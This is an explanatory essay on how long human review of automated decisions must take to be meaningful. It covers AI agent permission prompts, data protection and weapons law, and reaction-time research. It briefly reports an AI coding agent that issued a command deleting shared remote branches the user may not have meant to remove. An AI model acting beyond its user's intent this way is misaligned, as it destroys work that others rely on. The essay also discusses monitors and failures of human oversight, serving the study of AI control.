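# How much review time makes human approval of automated decisions meaningful

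## What a human approval is supposed to do

An approval gate is a point where an automated system stops until a person says yes or no. Armed forces, insurers, hospitals and software companies use such gates on the theory that a person will notice when the machine is wrong.

Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI company Anthropic, has a simple approval step. The tool is an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by running commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it shows a prompt before a command and runs the command only if the developer approves. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's incident log. A user told the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, built a pattern that matched some of them, and issued a command to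 delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on her own machine. If the command had required her approval, her answer would have decided whether a misreading destroyed work that other people might still need. She would have answered by reading a line of text and pressing a key, probably while doing something else.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent systems in production and found that 15 of them use approval prompts at the moment of action. They note that one request to restructure a login module can set off dozens of these prompts.

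### In the loop and on the loop

A system with an approval gate keeps a person *in the loop*, meaning it cannot act until that person approves. When a person is *on the loop*, the system acts on its own while the person watches and can stop it. The US military uses this distinction to classify weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes in-the-loop weapons as those that engage only targets an operator has selected, and on-the-loop weapons as those whose operator can monitor and halt an engagement. When a weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention, the person is out of the loop.

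If the person does nothing, a human-in-the-loop system holds the action, whether or not it is sound, while a human-on-the-loop system lets it proceed. Requiring approval would be safer if inattentive people did nothing, but a distracted developer presses yes to clear a prompt that blocks her work, and the dangerous command runs with her name on the approval.

Whether a human must approve each engagement depends on the operating rule as much as on the hardware, so the same machine can run either way. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drone. Its maker, Anduril, has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on whether to engage.

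Writers disagree about what it means for a person to be "in the loop". *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) includes anyone who can intervene in an individual decision, even people whom others would call "on the loop", and whether or not their involvement is useful. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter scheme from Kevin Baum and Johann Laux, in which a person in the loop is a part the process needs to produce any output, while a person on the loop stands outside the process and can correct it. Only correction counts as oversight under this scheme, so a required approval that someone gives as a matter of routine does not. The scheme separates whether the system needs the person's click from whether the person's judgement makes a difference, two questions that the term "human in the loop" tends to conflate.

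*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that an AI agent's approval prompts make its user the overseer as well. The developer who should be suspicious of a command the agent proposes also wants the task finished.

### Nominal approval

An approval is nominal if the reviewer would have given it whether or not the proposed action was wrong. The test is to compare two cases that differ only in the command the developer is asked to approve. In one, the command deletes three abandoned branches on her own machine, and in the other it deletes forty on the shared server. If she would have approved both, her approval of the harmless command was nominal too, even though it was correct.

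The definition of a meaningful approval doesn't include how long the review takes. An experienced developer may approve a safe command within a second and still meet the definition, because they understood the command and would have rejected a dangerous one. A manager who studies a file for an hour doesn't meet it if she signs because she had no real option to refuse.

Although nobody can rerun a single decision, an experimenter can plant errors and count how many the overseers catch. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) contrast this approach with a checklist in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements*. A checklist might record that the overseer has had training and has a stop button. A test would have overseers monitor a system for a set period and measure whether they detect bad outputs, step in when necessary and override those outputs correctly.

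*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of this sort that Anthropic ran on its permission prompts. The 1,053 paid testers did coding sessions without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The other 910 would presumably have approved the real command too, so their approvals were nominal. The testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them more careless than they would be at work. But the planted commands were obvious, and even attentive people miss subtler errors.

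An approval can also be meaningful for one kind of error but not another. For example, someone who approves every file edit without review may still stop to consider a deletion. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, found that scrutiny ranged from careful review to blanket approval, and that 69.2% of survey respondents were less likely to let an agent delete files.

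### What a sign-off is for

Catching errors is only one reason to require human approval. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a human in the loop may play, including slowing a process down and preserving someone's job. Three of the nine are most relevant to approval gates.

The obvious role of human approval is to correct the system's errors. One example is MIDAS, a system that Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud. A later audit found that 93% of the accusations the system made alone were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that reviewers stopped many false accusations, though they also let many through.

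A signature may instead serve to make somebody answerable for the outcome. Crootof and colleagues think this can be legitimate when the person has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. A person who lacks these becomes what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who absorbs the blame. If an organisation only wants somebody to hold responsible, a nominal approval serves that purpose as well as a genuine one, which may help explain why so many approval steps go untested.

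Human approval is also supposed to show respect for the person the decision affects. Some argue that letting a machine decide something important in someone's life treats that person as a bundle of data, and that having a human decide does not. In the strong form of this argument, the presence of a human is enough. In the weaker form, the human also has to act, for example by considering circumstances the system left out or giving the affected person a way to contest the result.

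The evidence from here on is mainly about catching errors. Of the three purposes, this is the one that can be tested by counting, and the other two partly depend on it. It is hard to hold a reviewer responsible for a mistake she had no chance of finding, or to say that she showed respect to someone whose file she did not read.

### Look, recognise, act

Two rates describe how well a gate works. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong or dangerous proposals that the reviewer stops. The *false stop rate* is the share of sound proposals that the reviewer stops. Neither means much without the other, since a reviewer can reach a catch rate of 100% by refusing everything.

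Anthropic's engineers faced this trade-off when they built a classifier, a model that reviews commands in place of a person. Its quick first stage caught 93.4% of a small set of real commands that had overstepped what the user wanted, but it also wrongly stopped 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding a slower second stage to recheck flagged commands cut false stops to 0.4% but also lowered the catch rate to 83%.

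For a human reviewer the catch rate breaks down further. To stop a bad proposal she has to look at it, recognise what is wrong with it, and act on what she has recognised:

catch rate = P(look) × P(recognise, having looked) × P(act, having recognised)

In the branch example, looking means reading the command and not just the button. Recognising means seeing that the pattern matches branches on the shared server. Acting means refusing, even with a deadline an hour away. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division, in which error detection depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work.

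Because the factors multiply, one low factor is enough to make the catch rate low. A reviewer who manages 95% on each has a catch rate of 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. If she reads only 15% of the prompts, roughly one in seven, her catch rate drops to 13.5%, even with the other two factors still at 95%. The rate is the same if she instead recognises only 15% of the errors she reads, or has the standing to refuse only 15% of those she recognises. We therefore can't tell from the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment by itself where the testers failed, though with commands that blatant, the most likely explanation is that most of them did not look.

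The right remedy depends on where review fails. If reviewers read 15% of proposals, recognise half of the errors they read, and act on 95% of those they recognise, they would catch about 7% of all errors. Training them to recognise every error they read would raise that to only about 14%.

Habituation, the decline in attention to a repeated prompt, makes reviewers less likely to look. Automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated system (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, 2024), can affect both whether they look and whether they recognise a problem. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that appear to provide control but don't. It proposes testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection to judge independently. Expertise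 and evidence mostly affect whether reviewers recognise a problem, while authority and protection affect whether anyone acts on it.

The formula leaves out lucky refusals. A reviewer who rejects one prompt in thirty at random, without reading any, will on average stop one in thirty dangerous commands and one in thirty sound ones. The counterfactual test can therefore be stated numerically. If a reviewer's catch rate equals her false stop rate, her answers carry no information about the proposals.

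### Why a high approval rate proves nothing alone

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic thinks a rate that high suggests many of them click by reflex. The planted-command experiment supports that interpretation, but the approval rate alone does not.

Suppose that 1 proposal in 1,000 is dangerous. A reviewer who stops every dangerous proposal and nothing else then approves 99.9% of what she sees. Claude Code users refuse 30 prompts in every 1,000, so on this assumption at least 29 of those 30 are not dangerous, though users may have other good reasons to refuse them. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the tool submits for approval, against 3% of single commands. Users evidently can reject what the tool proposes, but a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command does, so part of the gap may have nothing to do with attention.

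The table follows a million proposals, 1,000 of them dangerous, past reviewers who never stop a sound one.

| Catch rate | Approval rate | Dangerous proposals that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.900% | 0 |
| 90% | 99.910% | 100 |
| 15% | 99.985% | 850 |
| 0% | 100.000% | 1,000 |

A reviewer who approves everything has an approval rate only 0.1 percentage points higher than the best possible reviewer. The two middle rows are close to real measurements. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89% of the same commands.

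A developer who answers 100 prompts a day for 250 working days sees 25,000 prompts and 25 dangerous commands in a year. If she catches 90% of the dangerous commands, two or three get through, and if she catches 15%, about 21 do. At the lower rate, her approval is very little evidence that a command is safe. The chance that it is dangerous falls only from 1 in 1,000 before she reviews it to about 1 in 1,180 after she approves it.

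### Time available, time spent and time needed

"Review time" can mean three things. *Time available* is how long the situation or workload lets a reviewer spend on one decision. *Time spent*, also called dwell time, is how long the reviewer takes to decide after seeing an item. *Time needed* is how long a competent reviewer needs to reach a stated catch rate with the information shown.

In the branch deletion example, the time available, the time spent and the time needed are all different. The system does nothing until the developer answers, so she has more or less as long as she likes. She might need two minutes to work out which branches the pattern matches and whether colleagues still use them. If she spends two seconds, the review fails even though the system has not rushed her.

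The time a reviewer needs for the same decision depends on what the prompt displays. A list of the matching branches, with the date of the last change to each, might cut the two minutes to ten seconds. If the prompt shows only the pattern, she has to look elsewhere for the answer.

A heavy workload can leave too little time for review even when no single item is urgent. A reviewer with 240 files to clear in an eight-hour shift has two minutes for each. If each file needs five minutes, even a conscientious reviewer will either fall behind or sign some files without a proper review.

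In an emergency, the time available can shrink to almost nothing. Crootof and colleagues cite sixteen known crashes in which Tesla's driver-assistance software turned itself off less than one second before impact, returning control to the driver. These cases involved no approval gate, but the same comparison applies between the time a person has and the time they need. Even a willing driver cannot look up, understand the situation and steer in less than a second.

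## What law and military policy require of the reviewer

Laws in Europe and the United States often require a person to take part in automated decisions, but they seldom state how long that person must spend on a case. They deal instead with what the reviewer knows, how competent she is and whether she can change the result. Courts and regulators have worked on these questions most in European data protection law.

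### Token involvement in data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as a refusal of credit. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Because of the word "solely", the scope of the right depends on what counts as human involvement. If a signature alone were enough, a company could avoid the rule by having someone approve every decision without reviewing it.

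European regulators' guidelines on automated decision-making, revised in February 2018, do not let a company avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Someone who routinely applies the machine's output without actually influencing the result does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. This standard is close to the test for a nominal approval, but it sets no minimum review time.

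In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice widened the rule in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders a score estimating how likely a person is to repay. After a lender turned a woman down, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

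Having a loan officer at the end of the process therefore does not automatically make the decision a human one. The judgment does not specify how much reliance on the score is too much. A high rate of agreement between staff and score would not settle that question, just as the 97% approval rate in Claude Code does not show whether users read the prompts.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered whether Uber's employees had meaningfully reviewed decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts after the company's software flagged signs of fraud. Uber said that employees on a risk team in Kraków had looked into the cases. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had failed to show that the employees' part in the decisions was much more than symbolic, partly because the company had not explained their qualifications and knowledge. The court expected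 Uber to prove that a real review had happened, and it reached its decision without any figure for minutes per case.

The UK has since written the idea into statute. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The provisions, which took effect in February 2026, let companies automate most significant decisions without fitting a narrow exception, as the old rule required. Companies that do so must inform the people affected, let them give their side, and offer them human intervention and a way to contest the outcome. Decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as health records, remain under tighter limits. For most other decisions, meaningful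 human involvement now affects only which safeguards apply.

The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, says in its guidance on AI and data protection that reviewers should weigh and interpret a recommendation, consider other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. The 2025 Act also allows ministers to specify by regulation which cases do or do not have meaningful human involvement. Ministers could use that power to set a minimum review time, but the Act does not require one.

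### The EU AI Act and California's insurance law

Article 14 of the EU AI Act focuses on the design of the system, whereas data protection law starts from the person affected by a decision. It requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes many used in hiring, credit and policing, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, their own tendency to over-rely on the machine. This is a weak requirement, because a reviewer can know that people over-trust software and still approve the next item unread. A separate article requires the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority,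 and to support them.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider two checks disproportionate, so it may not apply in some of the settings where a false match would do the most harm. Uber had also said that two employees had to agree before it deactivated a driver, but a second reviewer helps only if she does her own checking.

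Article 14 of the AI Act was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as biometric identification and hiring, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The change needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. In the same proposals, the Commission suggested rewording Article 22 of the GDPR to clarify when companies may rely on solely automated decisions.

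California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is narrower than Article 14 but more specific about the reviewer's work. A health insurer may use AI to help process requests for treatment, but only a licensed physician or other licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The reviewer must reach the decision by "reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Article 14 requires only that the reviewer be able to perform a review, not that she perform one.

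California sets only upper limits on the time for these decisions. An insurer normally has five business days to answer a request for treatment, or 72 hours if the patient faces a serious and imminent threat. The deadlines protect patients from long waits. But if an insurer has too few doctors, answering late visibly breaks the law, whereas hurrying the reviews does not.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

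United States military policy sets a looser standard. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) is the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, first issued in 2012. According to the department's summary, commanders and operators must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 government white paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions within one weapon.

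A commander can exercise judgement in this sense without an approval gate, by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon that then selects its own targets. The directive's requirements for people mainly concern preparation. Operators need training in what the system can and cannot do under realistic conditions, and an interface that trained operators can readily understand. The directive's time requirement applies to the weapon, which must complete an engagement within the time frame and area its commander intended, or else break off or obtain further input from the operator. The directive does not specify how much time the operator should get to provide that input.

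Senior officials make a more deliberate check long before any engagement. They must approve a covered weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that the defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days, with the reasons and expected duration. They add that the Pentagon need not report again if the waiver lasts longer than expected.

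The directive has been under revision since June 2026, when President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and ordered annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had no fixed revision cycle before. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security discussed the directive's definitions. The memorandum calls for "controllable" systems and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A person on the loop would satisfy that definition, so it doesn't support requiring someone to approve each action.

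In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis of the risks, and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including from systems that only recommend targets. Basumallik and colleagues quote the line "speed wins" from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy, which suggests that the pressure is to move faster.

### The bills in Congress

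Senator Mark Kelly's bill S. 4682, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, would require weapons to give operators enough information about their status and "decision logic" to understand and control them. Operators would have to be able to intervene or end an attack "when appropriate given system design", a phrase that could allow weapons that don't let them do so. The bill also calls for regular tests of whether operators can still identify targets by hand, and a way for them to report a poor interface or an unreliable weapon without fear of reprisal.

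Kelly introduced the bill in June 2026, and it went to the Senate Armed Services Committee, which put much of the bill's content into its draft of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which Liang says has lacked a clear definition, and requires systems to provide, among other things, a means of intervention and adequate monitoring data. It does not mention the waiver in the existing directive, so Basumallik and colleagues find it unclear whether the Pentagon could still skip the senior review in an emergency.

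The version from the House Armed Services Committee, H.R. 8800, is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. It would give the department a year to update its policy, including procedures to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending a use of force. It goes further in that it would extend the directive to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. An officer may approve a target from a list produced by software, as in Gaza and Iran, and then send an ordinary aircraft to strike it. A rule that covers only the autonomy of the weapon would not apply to the officer's approval of the target, which is the approval that matters most.

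Basumallik and colleagues compared the two versions of the defence bill in July 2026, while negotiations were under way, and cautioned that the final text on autonomous weapons might differ substantially from both.

A separate House bill, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, comes closest to requiring human approval. Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced it in July. It would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any decision to use an autonomous or AI-enabled system for an intentionally lethal purpose, though the "or" might allow supervision without approval. For the first five years, a commander or operator would also have to verify each target with a source not generated solely by AI. Missile defence would be exempt. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, such limits are most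 likely to pass in the annual defence bill.

The requirement for a second source is the most concrete in any of these military texts. A second source gives the reviewer something to compare with the machine's answer, so she is more likely to recognise an error. Fetching it also takes some time, although the bill sets no minimum. The bill's reporting requirement is less useful. The Pentagon would have to tell Congress how far the new procedures had prevented or delayed the use of force, but that figure would combine attacks that a reviewer was right to stop with those she should have allowed. Congress could not calculate the catch rate or the false stop rate from it.

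### The argument over open standards

| Rule | Information and competence | Power over the result | Minimum time per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with guidelines | All relevant data; competence to change the decision | Authority to change it | None |
| UK 2025 Act, with guidance | Recommendation and other factors; competence to disagree | Authority to go against it | None |
| EU AI Act Article 14 | Understanding of the system's limits and output | Override, reverse or stop | None |
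| California SB 1120 | Patient's history and circumstances; clinical licence | Reviewer makes the decision | None |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Understandable interface; training | "Appropriate levels" of judgement | None |
| S. 4682 | System status and decision logic; training and tests | Intervene or end the attack, where the design allows | None |
| House bill of July 2026 | Second source not exclusively from AI | Oversight or approval | None |

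Lawmakers have good reason not to set a minimum review time. A crew facing an incoming missile may have seconds, while a doctor reviewing a refusal of surgery has days. A minimum long enough to help the doctor would leave the crew undefended. Better displays can also shorten the time a reviewer needs, so a minimum written into a statute may become outdated. Basumallik and colleagues see this risk in detailed rules for autonomous weapons generally, and suggest that the rules expire after one or two years so that Congress has to reconsider them.

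These arguments are strong against setting one number for every kind of review, but much weaker against setting a number for a particular job. US law already limits how many slides a cytology technician, who looks for cancerous cells under a microscope, may examine in a day.

Critics worry that a reviewer can meet an open standard with only a glance. For example, a licensed doctor could have the patient's full file available on her screen and undisputed power to approve the treatment, but sign the refusal without opening the file. Reporters described something similar at the insurer Cigna. The doctor in this example would have the information, competence and authority that most of these rules require. She would violate SB 1120, which requires her to consider the file, but her signature would look the same as the signature of a colleague who had read every page.

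Most of the rules help a reviewer recognise an error and act on it, but do very little to make her check for one. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor at Caucasus International University, makes a related criticism of the Senate's defence bill in Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). He considers the bill a step forward, but thinks that without ways to hold people accountable it may preserve only the appearance of human control.

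Defenders of open standards can reply that an auditor can judge a review without timing it. She can check what the screen displayed when the reviewer decided, whether the reviewer had the power to refuse, and what happened to colleagues who did refuse. The Amsterdam court did roughly this when it asked who Uber's reviewers were and what they knew. S. 4682 would make such audits easier for weapons because it requires records of target data, decision logic and operators' actions that are good enough for later review. It also orders the Pentagon's testing office to publish benchmarks for "human-machine team performance". If those benchmarks included planted errors, they would directly measure how often reviewers catch errors.

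The reply is convincing when the reviewer lacked the evidence or authority to reject a decision. It is less convincing for the doctor who did not open the file, because an audit would find that she had both. Testing her with planted errors could reveal that she was not checking the evidence, but none of the rules in the table expressly requires such tests.

An audit also needs an auditor with access and staff. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons. The testing office would have to certify weapons under S. 4682 and check them under the Senate's draft, but Liang notes that it faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. A driver can make Uber explain itself in court, but people under attack have no comparable way to question the operator's review.

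Review time can still be evidence where the law sets no minimum. If a log shows that the doctor spent four seconds on a forty-page file, she almost certainly did not read it. A log showing ten minutes would be much weaker evidence that she did, since she may have been doing something else. The operator records in S. 4682 could include such times, although the bill does not expressly require the Pentagon to log them.

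## How much time a judgement needs

Nobody can read a forty-page file in four seconds, but it is harder to say how long a competent doctor would need. Psychologists have spent over a century studying a general form of this problem, the *speed-accuracy trade-off*, which is the tendency of quicker decisions to contain more errors. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) traces the first demonstration for choices to 1911, when Henmon had people judge which of two lines was longer and found that their accuracy varied with the time they took. Later researchers found the same trade-off in monkeys, bumblebees and house-hunting ants.

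The leading explanation is that people gather evidence bit by bit and answer once they have enough. For example, an inspector deciding whether to accept a batch of parts can examine them one at a time until the evidence for one answer is strong. If she stops with weaker evidence, she finishes sooner, but a few unrepresentative parts are more likely to mislead her.

### A measure of telling good from bad

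To apply the trade-off to an approval gate, we need a measure of accuracy that a reviewer can't improve just by refusing more often. Psychologists use d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which combines the catch rate and the false stop rate:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false stop rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A reviewer who stops 84% of bad proposals and 16% of sound ones therefore has a d′ of about 2. If she stops the same percentage of both kinds, her d′ is 0, whatever that percentage is.

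Anthropic's command classifier shows why this is useful. Adding the second stage lowered the catch rate, but it cut false stops so much that d′ rose from about 2.9 to about 3.6, which means the classifier got better at telling the two kinds of command apart.

### The curve and a worked example

Researchers commonly describe the growth of d′ over time with this equation, which *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer* credits to Wickelgren:

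d′(t) = L(1 − exp(−b(t − d))) for t > d, and 0 before that

Here t is the time since the item appeared. L is the ceiling, the best d′ the reviewer could reach with unlimited time and the evidence in front of her. The delay d, which is in seconds and unrelated to d′, is how long she takes to start doing better than chance, and b is the rate at which she improves after that. She reaches about 63% of the ceiling after d + 1/b seconds, as *Hierarchical structure and memory mechanisms in agreement attraction* explains.

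The table shows results for a reviewer with L = 3, b = 0.1 per second and d = 3 seconds, values invented to show how the curve behaves. It also gives her results with poor evidence, where L is 0.5. The catch rates assume that she wrongly stops 5% of sound proposals in every case.

| Time spent | d′, good evidence | Catch rate | d′, poor evidence | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.54 | 13% | 0.09 | 6% |
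| 10 seconds | 1.51 | 45% | 0.25 | 8% |
| 20 seconds | 2.45 | 79% | 0.41 | 11% |
| 60 seconds | 2.99 | 91% | 0.50 | 13% |

With good evidence, the reviewer's judgement improves far more between 5 and 20 seconds than in the next 40. If the evidence is poor, she judges no better after a full minute than she would after five seconds with good evidence. In the branch deletion example, she can't learn which branches the pattern matches by looking at it for longer. Extra time helps only if she can use it to look them up, which raises the limit on how well she can judge.

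The equation can also be solved for the time needed, once we choose a target:

t = d − ln(1 − d′/L)/b

At the same 5% false stop rate, the reviewer with good evidence needs about 21 seconds to catch 80% of bad proposals and about 40 seconds to catch 90%. She can't catch 95% however long she takes, because that would require a d′ of 3.29 and hers can't exceed 3. A claim that a task "needs 30 seconds" therefore means little without a catch rate and a false stop rate.

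People also differ in how quickly their accuracy improves with more time. Heitz describes an experiment, run with Engle, that gave people 200 to 700 milliseconds to identify a letter surrounded by distracting letters. People with low and high working memory began to beat chance at the same point and appeared to reach the same final accuracy. Those with low working memory improved more slowly in between, so a short deadline would make them look less competent than they are.

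Most of the evidence for the curve comes from quick decisions like these. A doctor reading a long file may learn nothing useful for ten pages and then find the one test result that contradicts the refusal, so her accuracy could rise in steps. The smooth equation is best treated as a rough guide for such work.

### What drivers take in over twenty seconds

Research on automated cars covers longer periods. A driver who has been reading while the car drives itself must work out what is around her before she can safely take over. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, measured how this knowledge grows with viewing time, using animated clips on a monitor rather than a car or a driving simulator.

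The 34 participants each watched 24 clips of a three-lane motorway, seen from a car in the middle lane with four or six others around it. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each one, the participant placed the other cars on a top-down view of the road and marked each as slower than, faster than or the same speed as their own. Two groups watched clips that ended at the same moment but started at different times, so the researchers could compare short and long views of the same final scene.

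The time people needed depended on what they had to report. They did not count the cars significantly better in clips longer than 7 seconds, or place them significantly better in clips longer than 12. Their judgements of relative speed were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds, the length of the longest clip. Lu and colleagues suggest that people must find the cars before they can track how each one moves. The eye-tracking data fit this explanation, since participants glanced at the mirrors less often as a clip went on.

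The policy group ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* argues for a five-second minimum before lethal engagements. It says driving research shows diminishing returns after about seven seconds. That interpretation fits the results for counting cars but not those for judging speed. For a weapons operator, the direction and speed of an aircraft may matter more than the number of aircraft on the screen.

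These figures probably understate how much time a real driver needs. The participants were young people at an engineering university who knew a test was coming and had no other task to distract them. The traffic never changed lanes or braked, and participants didn't have to decide or do anything. However, some may have forgotten car positions while they were filling in the answer. With only 34 people, the lack of a significant gain after 7 or 12 seconds doesn't prove that learning had stopped.

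Lu and colleagues conclude that no single warning time suits every traffic situation. That applies even more strongly to insurance files or software commands, where the reviewer has to interpret the evidence as well as see it. As in traffic, a reviewer can grasp one part of a situation long before another. For example, she may understand within three seconds what a command does but need two minutes to find out whom it affects.

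The time needed also depends on how obvious the error is. Lu and colleagues cite a 1988 study by Oestmann and others in which radiologists looked at chest images for a quarter of a second. They detected 70% of obvious cancers and 30% of subtle ones, compared with 98% and 74% when they could look for as long as they liked. A test in which all the planted errors are obvious would therefore overstate how well a hurried review works.

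The time needed also varies widely between people and situations. Eriksson and Stanton found that drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing urgent was happening, according to the trade publication EE World. A limit based on the average would give many of them too little time.

### Time pressure when a machine gives advice

A reviewer at an approval gate also sees a machine's answer, and she may rely on it more when time is short. The evidence for this effect is mixed, although *Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a way to measure reliance on AI, calls it "robust". Much of the difference between results seems to depend on when people see the advice. Time pressure tends to increase reliance when they see it before forming their own answer. When they answer first, time pressure has less effect and can even make them follow the advice less.

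*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested both orders. Online participants chose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by applying a list of logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The researchers measured *overreliance*, the share of second-best and wrong recommendations that participants followed. They created time pressure with a 60-second countdown for each alien, though participants could continue after it ran out.

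In the larger experiment, each of the 316 participants worked either with or without timers. When the advice came first, the timers cut the average time per puzzle from 76 to 41 seconds and raised overreliance from 41% to 59%. When participants answered before seeing the advice, the timers raised overreliance only from 36% to 44%.

Average accuracy reflected little of this change. When the advice came first, accuracy fell only from 0.77 to 0.74 on a scale where a second-best medicine counted as half right. People who relied more on the AI also accepted more of its correct answers, which offset much of the harm. A manager who looked only at average accuracy would have seen little reason to worry, even though reviewers were now following most of the faulty recommendations.

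An earlier experiment by the same team, with 159 people, found no significant increase. Each participant alternated between blocks with and without timers, and people who had worked with a timer stayed fast in blocks without one, which made the two conditions harder to compare. If that also happens at work, reviewers who get used to rushing during a busy month may keep rushing when the queue shrinks.

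Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the time people had to form a first answer from the time they had to reconsider it after seeing the AI's suggestion. More time to reconsider made people more likely to follow the AI. The effect of time for the first answer depended on whether the task involved spatial reasoning or estimating a count. Participants generally stuck to their first answers.

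This is compatible with Swaroop and colleagues' result if hurried people tend to keep whichever answer they already have. That answer is their own if they have already committed to one, but at most approval gates it is the machine's, so a lack of time favours approval.

Results from airport screening are similar. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage. The shorter limit made performance worse when people worked alone or saw the automated advice before inspecting the bag, but not when they saw it afterwards. People who received the advice still mostly did worse than the automation alone.

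In the task closest to an approval gate, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) had participants accept or reject automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. Participants detected fewer of the automation's errors with 12 seconds per decision than with 25, according to the summary in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025). *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) also found that people disagreed with incorrect AI predictions more often when they had 25 seconds than when they had 10.

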